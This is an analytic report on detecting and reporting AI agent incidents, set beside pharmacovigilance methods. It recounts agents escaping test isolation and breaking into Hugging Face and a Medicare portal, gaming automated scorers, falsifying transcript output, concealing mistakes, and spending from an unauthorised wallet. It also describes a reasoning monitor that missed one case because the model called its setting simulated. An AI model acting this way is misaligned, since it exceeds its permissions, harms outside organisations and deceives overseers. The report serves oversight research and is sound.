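Replit had built its agent on other companies' models, so in this report's terms it was the customer and Lemkin was the end user. The public exchange was between Replit and Lemkin, and it is not known whether the model's developer received a report. Lemkin noticed quickly because the data was gone, and Replit responded quickly to a complaint that many people in the software business were reading. A user with a small following would have had to rely on the support desk.

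### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had intended the test machines to have no open internet access, but agents running the models got out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, looking for material to help them with the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected and responded to an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system".

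OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. In its technical report, OpenAI says it did so only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but staff did not connect it with the news. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its intruder. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

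OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on a shared server, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test of the same kind and decided the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July they took the server offline and fixed some weaknesses, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages were. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

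METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators also found that agents had falsified some of the output recorded in the transcripts, so even a full log needs checking.

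METR and Redwood did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of what OpenAI knew and when comes largely from OpenAI. Its order of events does match Hugging Face's notice and a Reuters report carried in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In the Reuters report, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained.

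### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked its public models' usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

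Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, longer than any first-report deadline in the laws described earlier. It used an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the email the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

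The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called how it gave notice unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information for their investigations. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

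OpenAI reported the incident the way a researcher would report a software flaw, describing a "security vulnerability" in its email. That procedure suits someone who has only found a weakness, but OpenAI's own agent had already used this one to enter the system. The agency therefore had a break-in to investigate as well as a flaw to fix. A tip-off inbox that staff check once a day is poorly suited to reporting a break-in.

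### The other published cases

Outsiders exposed one episode that OpenAI had kept to itself. From mid-May 2026, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers that had been almost unused for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in early September, although employees had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had considered the events similar to ones it had already shared. A few days later, researchers said the agents had reached at least a dozen more websites (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached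 at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The Nightingale researchers could rebuild the episode without OpenAI's logs because the agents had left traces on a public site, which an agent working inside a bank's network would not do.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, on 26 June, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that other models concealed mistakes, invented missing data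 or put files on public websites without asking the user. They date the earliest incident they cover to October, presumably of 2025, while Forlini dates the earliest of the 19 to January.

OpenAI also aims to publish such cases within six business days if they are ready to disclose, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, so the public may wait longest for cases like the Medicare breach. However, OpenAI can notify an affected organisation privately before it publishes.

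Anthropic began reviewing its old test runs two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the following day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July and says the affected organisations had not detected the activity. In one of the three cases, Claude had uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public store of software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had installed it. Anthropic learned that Claude was behind the package only when it read its own transcripts.

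In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

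In an older case, from April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users excessively. Millions of people could see the fault, users complained in public, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* traces the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later acknowledged that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off before release, but the ratings and other test results had looked good.

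The table lists the delays in date order. Each delay starts at the first known harmful act, and "knew" means the developer had recognised what its model had done.

| Case | Where the model ran | Records | Who noticed first | Until the developer knew | Until those affected knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | ChatGPT | Conversations and ratings, held by OpenAI | Users, who complained in public | About two days | Users saw it themselves |
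| Replit deletion, July 2025 | A user's project on Replit | Session history and backups, held by Replit | The user | Replit: within days; the model's developer: not known | The user saw it himself |
| Claude break-in, January 2026 | Anthropic's tests | Full transcripts | Anthropic, in its second review | About seven months | By September |
| Three Claude break-ins, earliest in April 2026 | Anthropic's tests | Full transcripts | Anthropic, in its first review | About three months for the earliest | Notices sent three days later |
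| DseWiki, from mid-May 2026 | Agents run by OpenAI | The wiki's public edit history, among others | Not clear; OpenAI knew before the press did | Not published | Public confirmation after nearly four months |
| Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | An internal OpenAI run | Records of the run | OpenAI, in a later review | At most 54 days | 84 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, 26 June 2026 | OpenAI's tests | The model's actions and reasoning | OpenAI | More than two months | Not published |
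| Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | OpenAI's tests | Transcripts at OpenAI; Hugging Face's own logs | Hugging Face | Nine days | Within five days, by its own detection |
| Claude Mythos 5, reported August 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute's tests | Transcripts | The institute | Not published | Not published |

### Why full records did not bring early discovery

Users noticed first in the two cases from ordinary use, and developers noticed first in most of the cases from their own tests. Users also noticed much faster. But this comparison overstates how well users detect misbehaviour, because a case from ordinary use normally becomes public only if a user has seen something wrong. If a customer's agent had been altering figures for months without anyone noticing, it would not be in the table.

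The longest delays all occurred where the developer had full records and could read them without anyone's permission. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Once it searched properly, it found three break-ins in about a day, so nearly all of the delay passed before anyone looked for them. OpenAI staff investigated the alert of 27 June but misjudged what they saw.

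Automated reviewers made mistakes too. In the hospital data case, the model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag the agent's behaviour. Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI case because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

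The Medicare breach, the wallet payment, the January break-in and the earliest of the April ones all came to light more than 30 days after they happened. If the developers had deleted their test records after 30 days, as Anthropic does with its customers' content, the records of these incidents would already have been gone. A developer that keeps content for only 30 days has to examine it within that time, and neither company was doing so thoroughly even for its own tests.

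Developers also can't count on the victims to notice. Of the five organisations in the table whose systems an agent entered and whose response is known, only Hugging Face is known to have detected the intrusion itself. Services Australia appears to have learned of the intrusion into its systems from OpenAI's email. Hugging Face's detection also led to other discoveries, because Anthropic started its review in response to OpenAI's announcement.

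Discovery may have become faster since then. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations. The most recent of its 19 cases, in which a model used as a grader tried to file fraudulent reports, happened on 6 October and was public ten days later, but one case is too few to establish a trend.

### How little the table says about customers

Developers can publish cases from their own tests without breaking a promise of confidentiality. They also ran many of these tests without the safeguards they apply to their products. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, so the same break-ins would be less likely when customers use the model. But those classifiers detect cyberattacks, whereas the Replit agent deleted a database it had ordinary access to.

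Evidence from ordinary use comes mostly from what users choose to share. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 case in which an agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable, and the user described it on X. The nearest thing to a survey is *Scheming in the Wild*, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, the centre's researchers reviewed more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026 and counted 698 incidents of scheming, such as deceiving users or acting against their instructions. Reports rose 4.9-fold over the six months.

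That rise may reflect worse behaviour, wider use of agents, or a fashion for posting about agents' failures. The count leaves out incidents that users didn't notice and those at companies that forbid staff to post their work. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants them to log such events systematically. This would improve the record only of incidents that the companies detect.

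Developers have begun to look for misbehaviour by models in ordinary use, as well as misuse by users. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a check on whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it takes consequential actions, such as making destructive changes. The check runs while the agent works and can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that it can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. The check is meant to catch the kind of accident that Lemkin suffered, so it could eventually supply the cases from customers' systems that the table lacks.

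### Estimating the incidents that nobody noticed

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can sometimes show how many are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked.

Here is how it would work for AI incidents, with invented numbers. In one year a developer's monitoring finds 40 incidents in customers' systems. Customers report 30, and 6 incidents are on both lists. The monitoring therefore caught 6 of the 30 that customers reported, or 20%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, then its 40 are 20% of the total, and the total is 200. In general,

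N = n1 × n2 / m

where N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of incidents on both. The two lists contain 64 different incidents, so about 136 escaped both channels. The result is sensitive to m when m is small. With 3 matches instead of 6, the estimate would double to 400.

The calculation requires the two channels to be independent, meaning that an incident the customer reports is no more and no less likely than any other to be found by the developer. In practice both channels tend to catch the same conspicuous incidents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 conspicuous incidents and 1,000 quiet ones, and that each channel catches half of the conspicuous ones and 1% of the quiet ones:

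| | True number | Found by the developer | Reported by customers | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Quiet | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,100 | 60 | 60 | 25 |

The formula gives 60 × 60 / 25, or 144, but the true total is 1,100. A developer that trusted this estimate would believe it knew of most incidents, even though more than 90% had escaped both channels.

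The channels can also influence each other directly. If a customer's complaint prompts the developer to search its logs, the incident ends up on both lists and the estimate falls. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find unknown faults in OpenAI's models from users' responses. The method could work well for that, but its findings would make a poor second list, because the users who object in a conversation are probably also the most likely to report problems.

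Other kinds of dependence raise the estimate. If the developer monitors only customers whose content it stores, and most reports come from customers with zero data retention, few incidents will appear on both lists, even if the two channels together catch nearly everything.

Someone also has to recognise that two reports describe the same event. OpenAI and Hugging Face did this because both could see the same stolen credentials. A safety signal that gives only a category and a severity would be hard to match with a customer's report of a deleted table, and every missed match raises the estimate.

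The published cases don't provide usable numbers for the formula. Anthropic found the first three of its break-ins and the affected organisations found none of them, so m is zero and the formula gives no estimate. Estimating conspicuous and quiet incidents separately is a remedy for dependence, but the same problem limits it. In the invented example, it gives the correct estimate of 100 for the conspicuous incidents but none for the quiet ones, because their two lists of ten have no incidents in common.

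## Whether people who see harm report it: evidence from medicines and medical devices

Nobody has published a figure for how often businesses tell a developer that its model misbehaved. The longest record of a similar problem comes from medicine. A drug company doesn't see the patients who take its tablets, so it depends on patients, doctors and pharmacists to report problems. Regulators call unsolicited reports of this kind *spontaneous reports* and have collected them for some sixty years.

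### From a doctor's letter to national databases

In the late 1950s a German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. It reached more than 50 countries and caused severe limb deformities in babies. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* estimates that the drug affected about 12,000 infants, 40% of whom died.

In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, suggested a link between thalidomide and birth defects in a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, about 1.5% of babies normally had malformations, but the share rose to as much as 20% among babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. McBride could compare women who had taken the drug with women who had not, and the injury was so unusual and visible that it was hard to overlook. Few people who report an AI fault will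 have these two advantages.

The UK set up the Yellow Card Scheme in 1964 to routinely collect reports of suspected harm from medicines. The country's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the scheme. The MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum* lists speed, confidentiality and a readiness to report suspicions among its founding principles. Reporting is voluntary and open to health professionals, patients, parents and carers. Patients, who could not report until 2005, sent about 7% of the reports in 2014. By 2022, patients and the public sent 23%, excluding reports on Covid vaccines, according to Cave in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*. The scheme now receives around 60,000 reports in an average year.

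Other countries built similar systems. In 1968 the World Health Organization started a programme to pool reports from ten of them, and *WHODrug* puts its membership at 165 by 2019. The EU's database is called EudraVigilance. In March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began merging its separate databases for drugs, vaccines and other products into the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the new system did not change what companies must submit.

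Companies, unlike patients, must report harm. US rules (eCFR) give a drug's maker 15 calendar days to report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. The international standard, which the EU has applied since March 2026, sets the same 15-day limit for urgent reports. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) defines a reaction as serious if, for example, it kills or disables someone, threatens their life or puts them in hospital, and as unexpected if the product's official information doesn't mention it. An AI developer could apply the second test only if it published a list of its models' known faults.

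A report needs just four facts before a company can submit it to a regulator:

- a suspected reaction or other reportable event;
- a medicine that may have caused it;
- an identifiable patient;
- an identifiable reporter.

A report doesn't have to name the patient, since initials or an age can be enough. The reporter also doesn't have to show that the drug caused the event. If somebody reports an event without being asked, the company must treat it as a suspected reaction even when the reporter says nothing about the cause. The company must then try to get the missing details.

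The equivalent report from the bank whose agent deleted a table of payment data would be one line listing the deletion, the model, the affected system and the engineer's contact details. The sample contract clause discussed earlier requires more than that in a first notice. Regulators accept reports this brief because they would rather ask questions about a weak report than never receive it.

### How much goes unreported

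The best-known estimate comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for adverse reactions in a group of patients, then checked how many had been reported to the official system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

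The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions more reliably than others. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was still 95% for serious reactions. In another 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, where a doctor would have known what to look for, the median was 85%.

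More recent work doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away, but reporting rates vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Of 674 cases over six years, 4% were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. A single hospital can evidently do far better than a national average, so the 94% should not be assumed to apply in other settings, especially to the customers of AI developers.

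Even a 6% reporting rate can be enough to expose a common fault. In the earlier example, a model wrongly deletes live data about ten times a day across 1,000 companies. If the companies reported 6% of these accidents, the developer would receive about 18 reports a month. A fault that affected only ten customers a year would have slightly less than an even chance of producing any reports that year. Both calculations assume that somebody notices every accident and that each is equally likely to be reported.

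A few reports can also be enough when the harm is distinctive. Cave gives the example of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The MHRA received a small number of reports of calciphylaxis, a rare disease that causes non-healing wounds. These reports led to an extensive search for further evidence and then to a new warning in the product information.

### Why doctors don't report, and what has helped

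Bill Inman, the doctor who developed the Yellow Card Scheme, proposed in 1976 that health professionals fail to report adverse drug reactions because of what he called seven deadly sins, including complacency and fear of legal trouble. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) sorts the findings of 65 later papers under an extended version of his list.

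| Reason | Papers that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what or how to report | 86% | 38% |
| No time, forgetfulness or lack of interest | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on sale are already known to be safe | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Doubt that anyone can tell whether the drug was to blame | 34% | 34% |
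| No form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Belief that one case adds nothing | 28% | 24% |

This evidence comes from surveys, some with low response rates, and respondents may be more willing to say they were busy than afraid. Still, they cited ordinary obstacles, such as lack of time, more often than fear of lawsuits. If AI customers behave the same way, a developer that offered legal assurances but no simple reporting form would be addressing the smaller part of the problem.

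Fear may discourage reporting more in AI than in medicine, however, because a doctor who reports harm from a drug is usually reporting somebody else's product, while a bank that reports misbehaviour by its AI agent may have to admit a mistake of its own.

*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies of attempts to raise reporting. The most promising approach combined a teaching session with a reminder card and a report form. In five studies with 21,655 participants, it roughly tripled the number of reports, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 6 times. Reports of unexpected reactions, which regulators most want because they may reveal something new, rose nearly fivefold. One study found that adding questions about drug reactions to the hospital discharge form roughly doubled reporting.

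The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. All the studies took place in large hospitals in rich countries, and none counted false reports, so nobody knows how much of the increase came from them. The evidence was too weak to show whether several other remedies worked, including informational letters and emails, a link to the reporting form in the patient's electronic record, and government regulations combined with payments. The gap on regulations matters because lawmakers tend to try a legal duty to report first.

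*Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) pooled randomised trials of teaching people to report adverse drug reactions and found that workshops worked best. But García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the gains fade, so the teaching has to be repeated. Even if teaching tripled a reporting rate of 6%, 82% of reactions would still go unreported.

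The UK has tried to make reporting part of somebody's job. Cave counts 450 medication safety officers and 300 medical device safety officers in British hospitals. They file reports, encourage colleagues to do so, and receive warnings from the regulator in return. A developer could ask its larger customers to name someone to a similar role, as Anthropic already does for some firms that test security with its models. The information the developer sends back may be as valuable as the reports, because a customer that learns about accidents elsewhere has a reason to keep reporting its own.

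### Drawing a signal from poor data

In drug safety, a *signal* is evidence that a medicine may be causing a particular reaction. It is different from the safety signals that monitoring software sends. A regulator with a million incomplete reports cannot read them all with equal care, so it uses arithmetic to choose what to examine closely.

A common method is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR). It compares how large a share of one drug's reports concern a given reaction with the share for all other drugs. Here is an example with invented numbers:

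| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 49,500 | 50,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 200) / (500 / 50,000) = 0.10 / 0.01 = 10

Liver injury makes up 10% of the reports on Drug X but 1% of the reports on other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 10. By the usual rule of thumb, a combination of drug and injury deserves attention if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. It is about 157 here, and a value of 4 or more would arise by chance a little less than one time in twenty.

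Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis proposed these thresholds in 2001 and tested them on Yellow Card data for 15 new drugs. Of the 481 combinations that passed, about 70% were already known reactions, 13% were probably effects of the disease rather than the drug, and 17% needed further investigation. The method therefore helps sort reports but can't prove that a drug did harm. *Comparative Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Adverse Reactions Associated with Remdesivir and Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir* compares two Covid treatments using EudraVigilance reports and describes this type of analysis as exploratory.

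A developer could do the same with versions of its model. Suppose customers have sent in 1,100 incident reports, again with invented numbers:

| | Deleted data without being asked | Any other fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Older versions | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

PRR = (12 / 100) / (40 / 1,000) = 0.12 / 0.04 = 3

Chi-squared is about 13, so the new version passes all three tests, and the developer has reason to look into deletions. It learned this without reading any prompts, because each report only had to give the model version and the kind of fault.

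If customers report only 6% of every kind of fault, all four numbers shrink in proportion and the PRR stays at 3, although chi-squared falls and a rare fault may no longer pass. Under-reporting distorts the PRR when people report some faults, or some versions, more readily than others.

### Denominators, publicity and duplicates

The PRR compares a fault's share of reports between versions, not how often the fault occurs per task, so it can raise false alarms and miss real problems. Suppose the older versions cause 4 deletions and 96 other faults per million tasks, while the new version causes 4 deletions and only 28 other faults because the developer has fixed the rest. If customers are equally likely to report every kind of fault, the PRR for deletions is (4/32) / (4/100), or about 3.1. This looks like a warning sign, although deletions are no more frequent than before and other faults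 have fallen. A version that doubled every kind of fault would have a PRR of 1 for each, and the developer would see no warning.

The developer would also miss a fault that all the versions share. If deletions made up 12% of the reports on every version, the developer would see nothing unusual in its own files. It would need reports on other companies' models for comparison, which is a reason to send at least a copy of each report to a common database.

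Spontaneous reports don't show how many people took a drug, so a regulator can't use them alone to calculate how often it causes harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the same problem for AI, where no one can tell a more harmful system from a more popular one without a measure of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls for better reporting of how much people use each system.

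When a model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer is better placed than a drug regulator to calculate a reporting rate, because it can count the requests to each version. The count is metadata, so it is available even for customers with zero data retention. The developer could use it to calculate deletion reports per million requests. It still wouldn't know how many of those requests gave an agent access to a database, so a version that database engineers happened to prefer would look worse than it was. Developers can't count requests to models that customers download and run themselves.

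Publicity also distorts reporting. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes how reports of a reaction rise once it becomes notorious, and how reports about similar drugs can rise too. It also describes the Weber effect, in which reports tend to peak soon after a drug goes on sale and then decline. AI developers release new versions every few months, so a developer may always be comparing a new version, while reports are at their peak, with an older one that users have stopped complaining about. Comparing each version's first month with the previous version's first month would be fairer.

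The number of reports can mislead about how often a drug causes harm, as happened with the blood thinner dabigatran. After it went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the old drug it was replacing. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it. When the FDA checked insurance and hospital records in 2012, new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. A larger FDA study of older patients in 2014 found fewer bleeds in the brain with dabigatran but more in the gut.

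Duplicate reports can also create a false signal. An engineer at a bank, the bank's security team and the software company that supplied the agent might each report the same accident, and three reports are enough to meet the minimum for a signal. In the table of model versions, if six of the 12 deletions were duplicates, the PRR would fall from 3 to 1.6, below the threshold. Removing duplicates requires a date, a place or some other detail that identifies the event, which a report that gives only a category does not provide.

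### Hospitals' duty to report device failures

US rules on medical devices are a better guide than voluntary reporting by doctors to what would happen if the law obliged customers to report. A hospital must tell a device's manufacturer within ten working days if the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report deaths to the FDA, but it has to report injuries to the FDA only if it doesn't know who made the device. Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duty. The manufacturer then generally has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five if it must act quickly to prevent substantial harm.

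In 1990, Congress passed a law requiring hospitals to report harm from medical devices. Four years earlier, its auditors, the General Accounting Office, had estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to do so.

The law also bars private parties from using a hospital's report as evidence in a civil lawsuit, unless the hospital knew the report was false. A bank's notice to an AI developer has no such protection, and a contract between the two could not provide it.

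Even so, compliance has been poor. A quarter of a century after the duty to report began, large hospitals were still missing cases that should have been easy to recognise. In late 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, wrote the following year that some had failed to send required reports of deaths and serious injuries, and that staff often did not know the rules or had not been trained to follow them. He thought these hospitals were not unusual. But the FDA had chosen them because of their links to known problems, so the inspections can't be used to estimate a national rate of compliance, and no reliable estimate exists.

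One of the devices that prompted the inspections was the power morcellator, which cuts tissue into small pieces for removal through a small opening. If the tissue contained an undetected cancer, the device could spread it. Surgeons had used morcellators since the early 1990s, but the FDA did not receive its first report of this harm until December 2013. The device had worked as designed and the cancer appeared later, so a surgeon might never have thought of it as a device failure. Harm from an AI agent could go unnoticed in the same way if the agent carries out a plausible instruction and the bad results appear months later.

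### Sentinel: sending the question to the data

The FDA later checked dabigatran using a pilot version of Sentinel, a system that monitors drugs through routine health records and so does not depend on anyone deciding to report harm. The agency built Sentinel after Congress told it in 2007 to find ways of using such records. Large insurers and health systems take part. Each keeps its own records but arranges a copy in a common format, so that a prescription or a diagnosis appears in the same column everywhere.

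When the FDA has a question, it works with a coordinating centre to write a program that, for example, counts the new users of two drugs and the bleeds that followed. Each participating organisation keeps its patients' full records, runs the program on its own machines, checks the output and returns mostly summary figures. The centre then combines these figures.

Sentinel's records include people who took the drug and came to no harm, so they provide the denominator that spontaneous reports lack. They also include events that no doctor thought worth reporting, if their treatment was billed. Sentinel is weaker at finding unsuspected harms because most of its work begins with a particular question, often prompted by a spontaneous report.

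Like Sentinel, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards leave content in the customer's storage while software examines it, but they look for suspicious behaviour at one customer at a time. With a Sentinel for AI, a developer would run the same query on many customers' data and add up the results. The developer might count how many sessions with each model version included a command to delete data, and in how many of those the customer restored a backup within a day. If ten companies each had one such accident, the developer would see a total of ten.

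The main difficulty would be getting customers to record incidents in a common format. Hospitals already code diagnoses in order to be paid, but a bank has no commercial reason to keep a standard record of its agent doing something nobody asked for. The example uses the backup as a proxy for that record, which would also count deletions that an engineer ordered and later regretted. Customers would also have to agree to run the developer's program, and very small totals might reveal which company had the accident.

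### What the reports on medical AI contain

Some AI products already fall under a reporting system of this kind. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised 1,247 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. These devices are mostly much narrower than a general-purpose model, but their users, like a developer's customers, may not be able to tell when the software is wrong.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 such devices to reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's device database. It found 943 reports, of which 594 concerned two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The paper states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but this is inconsistent with its own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories make up 82%. On either figure,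 most of the devices had no reports.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with 903 devices, 52 of which had at least one report in MAUDE. The researchers also searched for safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. Of the 43 devices that had been recalled, 22 had neither a report nor a notice. The search relied on the names of devices and makers, so it may have missed some records. But about half of the recalls appear to have come about in some other way, perhaps because the manufacturer found the fault itself. The European notices also included many duplicates, and removing them reduced the number of relevant notices from 686 to 179.

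*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported harm for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. These low rates could mean that the devices are safe, but the reports omit so many details that they give little reason for confidence. According to Babic and colleagues, all 943 reports lacked the location of the event, about a third lacked its date, and 73% did not say whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to fill these gaps. In one case, the user of a glucose monitor refused to help the maker investigate.

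The categories were also unreliable. In both reports labelled as deaths, relatives said or later made clear that the device was not involved. Another report recorded an injury after a heart scan wrongly came back clear, but a human analyst had made the mistake. A system for relaying heart-monitor alarms had only two reports, so counting reports would have ranked it among the safest products, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

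Better sorting of the text can fix some of these problems. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 1,841 reports and assign the codes again. Its event type differed from the manufacturer's in 119 cases. Four people reviewed a sample of reports where at least one code differed. When they preferred one event type over the other, they chose the model's 88% of the time. In one report, the manufacturer had recorded an injury, although the text described a patient who stopped breathing during a scan and could not be revived. An AI developer with thousands of free-text complaints could sort them in the same way, but sorting can't recover a date or model version that the reporter left out.

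Babic and colleagues also describe faults that no single report could reveal. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is wrong, but a doctor who saw only one of them couldn't know that unless someone collected and compared the results. Doctors may also ignore a device that doesn't help, and then neither they nor the manufacturer has anything to report.

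The paper suggests that, to catch such problems, manufacturers send the FDA a regular update, perhaps every quarter, on how well each device performs and on changes in how and where people use it. The equivalent for AI agents would be for each large customer to report a figure periodically, such as how many of the agents' actions its staff had to reverse. It could do this without deciding whether the model was at fault in any particular case.

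### What medicine has standardised and AI has not

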